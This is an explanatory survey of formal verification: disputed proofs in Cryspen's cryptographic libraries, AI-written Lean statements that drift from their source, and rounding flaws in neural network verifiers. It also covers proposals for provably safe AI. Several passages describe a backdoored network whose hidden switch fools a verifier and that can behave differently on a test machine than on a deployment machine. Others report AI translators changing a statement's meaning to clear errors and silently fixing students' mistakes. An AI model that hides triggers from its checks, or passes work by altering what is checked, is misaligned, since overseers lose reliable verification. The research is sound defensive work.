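Developers and critics can disagree about how much a proof covers. In 2026, Cryspen, a company that publishes partly verified code, had such a disagreement over its cryptographic libraries with Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, which sells security services. On 5 February, Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities. In the most serious, a program numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter, which returned to 0 after about four billion messages. The encryption is secure only if no number repeats, so an attacker could then read or forge messages.

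A week later, Cryspen's chief research scientist replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that verified libraries do have bugs, but that for a decade these had appeared in unverified parts such as wrappers and platform-specific code. So far, nobody had found one in the verified code of libcrux, the company's main library. In an older project, HACL*, the developers had twice found mistakes in the specifications. Bhargavan also said that Cryspen was making its documentation more precise.

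In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported three errors in the proofs for ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM saves space by compressing numbers from 0 to 3328 into d bits. Decompression multiplies the compressed number by 3329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually round by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the fraction, so here they should add 2^(d−1).

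Cryspen's specification instead added 1664, which is half of 3329, rounded down. That is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3329. With d = 1, the specification decompressed 0 to 832, but the standard gives 0. Symbolic Software says the two disagree on every input for the values of d in use. This is a slight exaggeration, since both decompress 0 to 0 when d = 11.

In the second error, the specification added polynomials in two different representations without converting one of them. In both cases, the program itself was correct. The third error was a false lemma that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit into one bit.

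All three errors survived because Cryspen's build system accepted the proofs without checking them. A setting would have turned on checking for the false lemma, but Symbolic Software found no automated run that used it. Cryspen's status page still listed the modules as verified. The two wrong specifications were statement gaps, but trying to prove that the code met them would have exposed them, because correct code does not meet a wrong specification. An attempt to prove the false lemma would also have failed.

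These three examples are consistent with Bhargavan's claim that nobody had found a bug in verified *code*, because the program was right in each, but they contradict the claim that the modules were verified. In *Verification Theatre*, last revised in June, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. The nine agree with Bhargavan's account of where bugs occur, but the other four are harder to reconcile with Cryspen's status page.

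The two sides also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software (2026) says that Cryspen closed four pull requests containing tested fixes and blocked Symbolic Software's account, and that Cryspen's chief executive later merged the same fixes under his own name. Bhargavan's post doesn't discuss this, but asks reviewers to be constructive and to allow time for investigation. By April, Symbolic Software had counted sixteen vulnerabilities in six projects and turned its criticism to hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code for verification (*The Verification Facade*, 2026).

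### Formal statements written by AI

In mathematics, a theorem's formal statement serves as the specification. AI models now write many of these statements, and Lean checks only that they are well formed. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often such statements miss the intended meaning. AI systems translated 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. A translation passed if Lean accepted it and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On a random sample of 59 cases from another system, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 54 times.

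Their own agent, which used GPT-5.2 with a search tool and access to Lean, produced 198 well-formed translations, of which 131 passed. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the other 67 were wrong, so at least 27% of the statements that Lean accepted differed in meaning from the textbook's.

In one exercise, the reader has to show that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The matrices are implicitly invertible, but mathlib gives every matrix an "inverse", which is the zero matrix if no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the premises of the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean version is false. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, which suggests that people also find such errors hard to judge.

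Showing GPT-5.2 Lean's error messages led it to write more correct statements, but also many more wrong ones that were well formed. Without tools, it wrote 54 well-formed translations, of which 45 passed and 9 failed. With error messages and a chance to try again, it wrote 203, of which 127 passed and 76 failed. A model can often get rid of an error message by changing what the statement means.

Newer models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrote well-formed translations for about 95% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83%. Opus 5.5 and another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then reviewed the 54 rejected translations and found four real errors. Most of the remaining rejections were the judge's mistakes. This doesn't establish an overall error rate, because nobody reviewed the accepted translations. Opus was also reviewing its own work,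 and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

The clearest of the four errors was in a statement meant to count the commutative groups with n elements. Opus's version compared them all using one default multiplication, so the count was always 1, even for n = 4, where the correct count is 2.

Translation errors are more common when the original text is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 of the incorrect steps, the system had silently corrected a small mistake. For example, if a student forgot to transpose a matrix, Lean rejected the translation because the dimensions did not match. The system then repaired the translation and checked a step that the student hadn't written.

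Published collections of formal statements also contain many errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* used automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections and found 398 defects that a machine could confirm. Such defects distort the scores of AI provers. Two provers solved none of 20 problems with confirmed defects, but after the problems were corrected, one solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead, because they are easier to prove.

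### Erdős problems solved in the wrong version

Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and AI companies have used them to test their systems. Many are in Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind project that translates open problems into Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports 291 corrected statements and distinguishes between translation mistakes, vague sources, and incorrect sources. All three have affected Erdős problems.

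Problem 707 was mistranslated. In a *Sidon set*, no two pairs of numbers have the same difference. In a *perfect difference set* modulo v, the differences give each nonzero remainder on division by v exactly once. For example, the differences within {1, 2, 4} give each remainder from 1 to 6 exactly once on division by 7. The problem's conjecture, that every finite Sidon set extends to a perfect difference set for some v, is false.

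*Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) explains that the existing Lean version of the conjecture accidentally allowed the modulus v to be 0. Numbers are equal modulo 0 only if they are the same number, and any finite Sidon set can be extended to an infinite set in which every nonzero integer occurs exactly once as a difference. So if the definition permits infinite sets, the Lean version is true even though the conjecture is false. ChatGPT wrote the Lean disproof of the real conjecture, but the human mathematicians checked the statement themselves and proved extra facts to confirm that its definitions behaved as intended.

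Problem 728 was vague. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that Barreto used AI to solve one reading before anyone knew which version Erdős had meant. Participants in an online forum then settled on the intended version. On 5 January 2026 Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to adapt its argument, and the next day Harmonic's Aristotle system produced a Lean proof.

The original statement of Problem 124 was itself faulty. Aristotle proved the Lean version without human help in November 2025. In Anh Nguyễn's Lean community discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that someone first had to check the statement, "before everyone goes crazy". Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Boris Alexeev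 of Harmonic considered the Lean version faithful to the conjecture on the Erdős problems website. Alexeev and Tao can both be right, since a faithful translation would keep the omission.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) cites DeepMind's finding that only 6.5% of 200 AI-generated solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct" when reviewers graded them. *LeanMarathon* presents a complete Lean proof as the remedy. Formalizing a solution would expose a broken argument, but the cases above show that it would not expose a correct argument about a misread problem.

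### What a reader still has to read

In February 2026 a system called AxiomProver proved a conjecture of Fel about certain sets of whole numbers. Its users gave it a description of the problem and the instruction "State and prove Fel's conjecture in Lean". According to *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), it returned one file with the formal statement and another with the proof. Lean can check the proof, but a person has to check that the statement matches Fel's conjecture.

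This matters even when both the statement and the proof are correct. In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists a short disproof by Levent Alpöge that has no unfinished steps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It shows that, for every constant C, some arbitrarily large sets of n points have more than n^(1 + C/log log n) such pairs. According to the package's description, this is weaker than another Lean statement, which requires at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ above 0. The difference is substantial because C/log log n shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Someone who read only that Lean had checked a disproof of the unit-distance conjecture would not know which result had been proved.

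A reader also needs the definitions used in the statement, the definitions used in those, and so on. The reader can skip lemmas that appear only in the proof, because Lean checks them. In a large project it may be hard to tell which is which, so *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that picks out the items a person has to check.

Checking the statement is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, even though its proof is about 17 million lines long. Mathlib states the hypothesis in only a few lines: if the zeta function is 0 at a number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean has to assign it a value.

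The definition of the zeta function in mathlib is more complicated, but a reader can rely on two theorems about it. The function equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function on the complex numbers excluding 1 has both properties, so mathlib's function is the right one. The reader then has to check that the last theorem in the 17 million lines is this statement, and not a different one with the same name.

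## Neural network verifiers and the network that actually runs

A neural network is an arithmetic formula with fixed numbers, so one can prove theorems about its outputs. Programs called neural network verifiers search for such proofs automatically. Most treat the formula as if it were evaluated with exact real numbers, but computers round, and the rounded result depends on the order of the operations. A proof about the formula therefore needs a further argument before it applies to the program that runs, and most verifiers don't provide one.

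### What a verifier proves

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. In the most common design, it then replaces a negative result with 0, a step called ReLU. For example, ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. A classifier has one output for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest output.

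Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make a network classify it differently. Verifiers therefore often try to prove *local robustness*, which means that every input within distance ε of a given input x gets the same label:

for every x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then class(x′) = class(x).

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs, which for images is often the largest change in any one pixel. An input x′ that violates the property is a *counterexample*. The property concerns a single x, so covering a test set of 10,000 images takes 10,000 proofs. The property is also a weak specification, since a network that labels every input "cat" satisfies it for every x.

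Verifiers can also prove other properties. In ACAS Xu, a standard test problem, 45 small networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and the properties concern which advice the networks give in which situations.

### Interval bounds on three neurons

The simplest way to prove robustness is to work out a range for every neuron. Consider a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and three neurons:

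- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The answer is "cat" if y is above 0 and "dog" otherwise. For the input (2, 1), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and y is 1.5, so the answer is "cat". Now let each input change by up to 0.25.

1. x₁ lies between 1.75 and 2.25, and x₂ between 0.75 and 1.25.
2. h₁ lies between 1.75 + 0.75 = 2.5 and 2.25 + 1.25 = 3.5.
3. h₂ lies between 1.75 − 1.25 = 0.5 and 2.25 − 0.75 = 1.5.
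4. y is at least 2.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Since y stays above 0, the answer is "cat" for every input in the region.

If the inputs may change by up to 0.5, the same calculation gives h₁ a range from 2 to 4 and h₂ a range from 0 to 2, so the lower bound for y is −0.5 and the proof fails. The network is still robust. The bound combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 1.5, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 2.5, and x₁ can't have both values at once.

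Better verifiers keep track of how neurons depend on the inputs. In this region neither ReLU changes anything, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5. Since x₂ is at least 0.5, y is at least 0.5. When the input to a ReLU can be either positive or negative, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines and uses those lines in its place. This method is called linear bound propagation.

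If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases. Plain intervals also prove the example with changes of up to 0.5 if the verifier cuts the range of x₁ into quarters, because the lower bound for y is then 0.25 in each quarter. α,β-CROWN, which won the main verification competition in 2025 and 2026, combines linear bounds with case splits.

Given enough time, a *complete* verifier will either prove the property or find a counterexample. An *incomplete* verifier may fail to prove a true property. Either kind is sound only if it never reports a proof of a false property.

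### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store real numbers as *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. The 64-bit format has 53 binary digits, so above 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵, it can no longer represent every whole number. The number 10¹⁶ + 1 falls halfway between two representable numbers, 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁶ + 2, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 10¹⁶. As a result:

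- (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0
- (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Suppose a neuron has two inputs that both equal 1, with weights 10¹⁶ and −10¹⁶, and a bias of 1. In exact arithmetic its output is 1. In floating-point arithmetic, a program that adds the bias last also outputs 1, but one that adds it after the first product outputs 0. The next layer can multiply this output by any weight, so the difference can change which class the network predicts.

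Many networks run on 32-bit numbers, where the same thing happens starting at 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Ordinary weights are far smaller, so rounding shifts the outputs only slightly. But the order of operations varies a good deal in practice. According to *TAO* (2025), the order depends on how the software splits up long sums, whether it merges several operations into one, and how the hardware schedules them, so the same network can give different outputs on different runs.

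Verifiers treat all programs that implement the same formula as the same network. As with treating 1/2 and 2/4 as the same number, this is justified only if the property being verified doesn't depend on which one is used. But one of these programs may classify an image as a cat when another does not.

Rounding can cause two kinds of gap. A statement gap occurs when people apply a true theorem about the exact network to the running network, which behaves differently because it rounds. A checker gap occurs when rounding in the verifier's own calculations leads it to certify a false statement about the exact network.

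### Counterexamples to proved robustness

The early attacks targeted MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the robustness question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver. These solvers use 64-bit floating-point numbers.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs that contradict MIPVerify's results on networks trained in the normal way. They took 32 images of handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs, all of which MIPVerify had reported as robust. For each image they did the following:

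1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer.
3. They made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to patches of the result, keeping those that brought it closer still.

They tried this against five ways of computing the same network on ordinary processors and graphics chips. In 82 of the 320 combinations, they found an image that the running network classified differently, although MIPVerify had ruled this out. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the other methods but rounds less accurately, failed on half its images and accounted for 32 of the 82 cases.

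These rates don't carry over to ordinary images, because the darkened ones were at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones, so its bounds happened to be loose enough to cover rounding error. But when Jia and Rinard also chose the network's weights, they built a network that CROWN reported as robust and found counterexamples on all five implementations.

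*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) describes an attack that exploits rounding inside the verifier MIPVerify. The network contains a neuron that computes ReLU(ωb − ω + 1), where ω is a huge number and b lies between 0 and 1. When b is 1, the exact output is 1, and the running network computes this correctly because it adds the bias last. The solver adds the terms in a different order and loses the 1 to rounding, so it treats the neuron as always off. Zombori and colleagues tested 500 versions of the network with 17 values of ω each, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time with all three solvers they tried.

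They then used the neuron as a hidden switch in a digit classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network adds one to its answer, so it classifies a 3 as a 4. Every test image is therefore vulnerable to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% were vulnerable, the same figure as for the classifier without the switch.

A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to spot, but an attacker can replace it with smaller weights spread across many layers. With ω = 2⁵⁴ and 50 extra layers, the weights only need to average about 2.1. Zombori and colleagues found that this version still worked almost every time.

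Zombori and colleagues also proposed a defence against the attack by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion before verification. The two huge weights then no longer cancel. About half the time this permanently disables the switch, and otherwise it lets the solver detect the switch. With this defence, MIPVerify found the problem for 98.3% of test images. They expected other numerical attacks to get past it.

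Verifiers can protect their own arithmetic by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Applied to (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ in that order, this gives a range from 0 to 2, which contains both possible outputs, 0 and 1. But many verifiers first simplify the network by merging layers. If the two large terms cancel during that step, the range contains only 1. This is correct for the network in exact arithmetic, but it excludes the 0 that a deployed program may produce.

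The designer of a malicious network can use such a neuron to detect how the machine adds. The network could then classify inputs correctly on the test machine but swap its classes on the machine where it is deployed. A verifier that is sound for exact arithmetic would approve it.

### False certificates from a verified certifier

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests whether these problems persist when the verifier has a machine-checked proof of correctness and does all its calculations with exact fractions. The verifier uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the gap between two outputs by at most L × d. If the winning class leads every other class by more than L × ε, moving the input by at most ε can't change the answer. In the three-neuron network L is 2, so the answer at (2, 1),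 where y is 1.5, can't change within a distance of 0.75.

Murray showed that rounding can make the program's certificates wrong even though L usually overestimates how fast the outputs change. For three image classifiers that run on 32-bit numbers, there are pairs of inputs that get different labels although the program certified one of them as robust at that distance. The distances were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002.

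Murray then restricted the search to cases a user would care about, namely real test images and the distances for which people normally certify these models (0.141 to 0.3). The search found no false certificates for the normally trained networks. Their rounding errors are very small, and most images pass by a wide margin.

In his last experiment, Murray changed the digit classifier's weights to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the total effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes nearly cancel, and L stays the same. But near a million, 32-bit numbers are 1/16 apart, so the calculation loses much of the signal. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of these. Similar changes to the other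 two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, the latter 7.9% of those issued for that network. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

This program has no known checker gap. Its theorems about the exact network are true, and the false certificates come from applying them to a different network. The practical risk looks small for someone who trains their own network in the normal way, but it is much greater for someone who verifies a network supplied by a stranger.

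### Hidden counterexamples

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs, which are hard to notice when a verifier reports a proof on a problem that no other tool can solve, because there is no other result to compare it with. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs of every property in a set of image-recognition problems, and no competitor found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound.

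Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* from networks with known counterexamples that verifiers were unlikely to find. They trained each network towards two conflicting goals, misclassifying certain planted inputs by a narrow margin and resisting the usual search methods everywhere else. They then discarded any planted counterexample that much stronger searches found, which left 206 of the original 260, spread over 26 small networks. A verifier that reports a proof for any of these problems is wrong.

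Three of the four verifiers tested reported such proofs. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 29 of the 30 problems on three of the networks. Its developers suspected its interaction with an outside solver, but nobody has established the cause. The 2024 version made no such errors, but it didn't support two of the three networks. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, also made none.

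α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same two networks, because both use the same library to compute bounds. The networks contained a layer that replaces groups of neighbouring values with their average. Suppose such a layer averages three values at a time from a row of five. If the window moves one place at a time, there are three averages. If it moves three places, there is only one. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and it gave no warning when this was false. It therefore computed correct bounds for a different network.

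The library's developers fixed this checker gap after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The bug also shows why agreement between verifiers can be weak evidence. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are separate programs, but they agreed on these networks because they shared the faulty code, as the Lean kernel and lean4lean did with nested types.

### Wrong answers at VNN-COMP

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the scoring rules, which stayed the same in 2026. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time scores zero. A tool should therefore answer only if its answer is at least 93.75% likely to be right.

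Thirteen tools competed in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the number of penalised answers in the main part of the competition:

| Tool | Penalised answers | Final place |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 13 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 4 |
| nnenum | 58 | 11 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 9 |
| ACT | 10 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 12 |
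| CORA | 1 | 6 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 |

The other five tools had none. They include second-place Vibecheck, which was written largely by AI, and third-place PyRAT.

The count includes violations reported without a valid counterexample, so not all of these answers are false proofs. Such reports probably explain Agate's total. In one set of problems about aircraft equipment, 45 properties were provable and 17 had counterexamples. Agate received 17 penalties and no credit for any proof. A tool that reported false proofs would probably have got some of the 45 right by accident. Agate's developer describes it as an early version still in progress.

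The penalties affected the ranking. NeuralSAT received all of its penalties on two sets of problems, where its points fell below zero. Without them, its correct answers on those sets would have added about 140 to its final score, enough to move it from fourth place to third. But a negative total on a set counts as 0, so once a tool's total is below zero, further mistakes on that set don't lower its final score. Agate scored −97,530 points on one set, which had the same effect on its final score as not entering that set.

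The competition also misses some false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so when tools disagree, they accept a reported violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. If nobody finds a counterexample, a false proof goes unpenalised. The 2026 competition included a version of SoundnessBench, but the organisers don't yet judge such problems by their known answers, though they say they will explore doing so. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed this set, received its only penalty there, and that one answer cost it first place on the set.

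Rounding makes it difficult to decide what counts as a counterexample. In earlier years the organisers accepted inputs that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another got credit for a "counterexample" just outside the limits. Since 2026 an input must lie exactly within the limits. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid and any tool that reported a proof is wrong. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the input gets its points, but no other tool loses any.

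The new rule makes the results reproducible by choosing one running network as the standard. Many of the tools still reason about exact arithmetic, so a tool could in principle correctly prove a property of the exact network and lose 150 points because of rounding in ONNX Runtime.

Until recently, tools could even differ in which property they checked. The competition's specification language, VNN-LIB, had no well-defined syntax, so every team wrote its own parser, and these parsers accepted slightly different syntax. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared parsing software.

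### Proofs for a separate checker

Since 2022, researchers have built verifiers that output a proof along with their answer. A small separate program can check the proof, as Lean's kernel checks the proofs its tactics produce, so users don't have to trust the verifier.

Here is an example of such a proof for the three-neuron network. Let the inputs change by up to 0.5 from (2, 1), and suppose that some input in this region gives the answer "dog", so that y is at most 0. Then the following statements hold.

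| Statement | Reason | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| y − h₁ + h₂ = −0.5 | definition of y | 1 |
| h₁ − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | ReLU never lowers its input | 1 |
| x₁ − x₂ − h₂ = 0 | x₁ − x₂ is never negative here | 1 |
| x₂ ≥ 0.5 | limit on the input | 2 |
| −y ≥ 0 | the assumption | 1 |

Multiplying each statement by the number in the last column and adding the results cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≥ 0.5. This is false, so no such input exists. The verifier may have needed a long search to find the multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do with exact fractions. If the verifier split the problem into cases, the proof contains a list of multipliers for each case. The checker must then also confirm that the cases cover the whole region, or it would have a checker gap of its own.

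Such a checker would have caught the mistake Zombori and colleagues exploited, because the solver's rounding could not have produced multipliers that work in exact arithmetic. It would also have caught the averaging bug if it built the statements directly from the network file. If it took the statements from the verifier, it would have checked a valid proof about the wrong network. Either way, the theorem is about exact numbers, so a correct proof would not have ruled out Murray's false certificates.

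The extra work is recording and storing the multipliers, and it grows with the number of cases. Zhou and colleagues also point out that each method works only with the verifier it was designed for, so it can't be used to test other tools. VNN-COMP doesn't require proofs yet, and Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

### Proofs about the rounded network

To cover the network that actually runs, a verifier must account for rounding in that network as well as in its own calculations. Another option is to run the network with exact arithmetic, but Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered this, and noted that nobody had yet studied how efficient it would be.

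Another way to get exact results is to restrict the numbers. Suppose every weight and every value passed between neurons is a multiple of 1/16. Each exact sum of products is then a multiple of 1/256. If the total rounding error in each sum always stays below 1/512, the program can round the sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 and recover the exact result, whatever the order of addition. This eliminates the difference between computed and exact results, but the designer has to train a network that works well with such coarse numbers.

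Other verifiers leave the network unchanged and add a margin for rounding. Murray's own certifier, for example, uses the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within ε of the input. The winning class must lead by enough to cover both the change the Lipschitz constant allows and the rounding error. A larger Lipschitz constant can't replace the separate bound, because rounding can move an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

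The new certifier rejected every certificate for which Murray had found a counterexample, and it still takes only milliseconds per input. On most of the models it certified almost as many images as before. The loss was larger for the colour photographs, but Murray recovered most of it by measuring the network's values in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment. ERAN was the only other public tool of this kind that Murray knew of for networks of this size. In its standard 32-bit form, it certified almost nothing on four of five image models.

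The guarantee assumes that the machine rounds every operation to the nearest representable number and keeps the remaining digits of very small results. Some systems replace such results with 0, and Murray covers those systems in an extension that he has not checked by machine. The theory also excludes smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because computing them involves further rounding. Jia and Rinard had already warned that error bounds for one method of computing a network may not hold for a faster one such as Winograd's, and urged developers to state which implementations their results cover.

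The label "floating-point sound" can mean that a verifier's bounds contain the exact result despite the verifier's own rounding, or that they contain whatever the running network outputs. Only the second meaning covers a network that detects the order of addition. PyRAT's developers use a similar phrase for their tool.

Murray proved the theory behind the new certifier in Rocq, taking some standard facts about matrices as axioms. A separate Python program issues the certificates, and nobody has proved that it follows the theory.

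## Formal proof in arguments that an AI system is safe

A proof of robustness covers only a network's outputs. Whether an output does harm depends on what happens next, and some researchers have proposed that powerful AI systems should come with proofs about those consequences too.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program arrives with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The paper proposes graphics chips, drones and DNA synthesisers that run only programs that pass this check. An AI system could write both the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. Nobody would need to trust or understand the AI system, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. One Metamath checker is only 300 lines of Python.

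They add that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. This is true if the rules are sound, but a checker can still accept a falsehood, as Lean did with the AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture.

Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that provable safety is the only path to controlling such systems. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of some premises has a proof from those premises. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a hostile AI system may find. That follows for a computer whose behaviour the premises describe completely. If the premises leave something out, the lack of a proof shows only that the property fails in at least one model of them. For example, Euclid's postulates don't imply that the circles in Proposition I.1 cross, but the circles do cross in the ordinary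 plane. Likewise, a power station may be safe because of facts that the premises omit.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this family of proposals a name, *guaranteed safe AI*, and a common structure with three parts:

- The *world model* takes a state of the world and an action by the AI system, and returns the probabilities of what happens next. If nobody knows the right probabilities, it can return a whole set of possibilities.
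- The *safety specification* gives the AI system's behaviour in that model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt.
- The *verifier* calculates this score, or a range that contains it. The system passes if the result is within agreed limits.

For example, suppose an AI system decides each minute whether to run the pump that fills a water tank 10 metres deep. A small program, called a *gatekeeper*, passes on the AI system's commands but keeps the pump off whenever a water-level sensor reads 9 metres or more. According to the world model, the sensor is accurate to within 0.2 metres, and the water rises by at most 0.5 metres a minute with the pump on and does not rise with it off. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10 metres.

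The proof is short. Suppose the level starts at 9.7 metres or lower. If the pump runs, the sensor read less than 9 metres, so the true level was below 9.2 and is below 9.7 a minute later. If the pump is off, the level doesn't rise. The level therefore never exceeds 9.7 metres. The proof uses no facts about the AI system, which could be a huge neural network.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated searches for failures are levels 4 and 5. They want at least level 8, where the verifier can measure how much it has left uncovered after a limited time. At level 9 it proves an upper bound on the probability of failure, and at level 10 people can also read the proof.

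### From the theorem to the tank

Someone who concludes from this proof that the real tank won't overflow relies on four premises:

1. The proof is valid.
2. The specification captures what people mean by "safe".
3. The world model matches the world.
4. The deployed system is the one in the model.

If a proof is invalid because of a rule gap or a checker gap, the certificate is worthless. For example, a faulty checker might approve a gatekeeper that stops the pump only at 9.9 metres. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that the rules need only be consistent, not fully sound, for theorems of the form "this program never does X" to be true. If the rules proved such a theorem but the program did X at step 1,000, one could also prove that it did by working through the thousand steps, so the rules would be inconsistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, assurance that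 the rules are consistent has to come from outside the system.

A specification can leave out something people care about. If it says only that a tank must not overflow, an AI system can satisfy it by never running the pump, which leaves the town without water. Requiring a minimum water level would fix that, but "harm" is much harder to define. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition under which an event is harmful if it causes an outcome worse than some default and an alternative would have led to a better one. Someone still has to choose the default. If the default for a patient is to stay ill, then under this definition a doctor who withholds a cure does no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that an approximate definition may work in ordinary situations and fail once a capable system optimises against it.

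The ways a program could harm other people's systems may be impossible to list in advance. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one reader asks how to specify that a program won't trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. A specification can forbid the program from contacting any other machine, but then the program isn't much use.

The world model can be wrong too. For example, if the tank has no roof, rain can raise the water level while the pump is off. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a probability to account for such errors. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance of error each minute, this bound is 99.99% for an hour but about 59% for a year.

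Finally, the installed system may differ from the one in the proof. A technician might replace the sensor with one that reads in feet, or the running program might round numbers that the proof treats as exact.

If the specification, the model or the installed system is wrong, the theorem about the tank is still true, so these are statement gaps.

### How much of the world a proof can cover

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), the best-known critique, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out internal bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proofs did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

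The threats that worry AI researchers are much harder to model than a landing. Tegmark and Omohundro imagined DNA synthesisers that operate only when given a proof of safety. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people means simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and nobody could measure the starting state of all of them.

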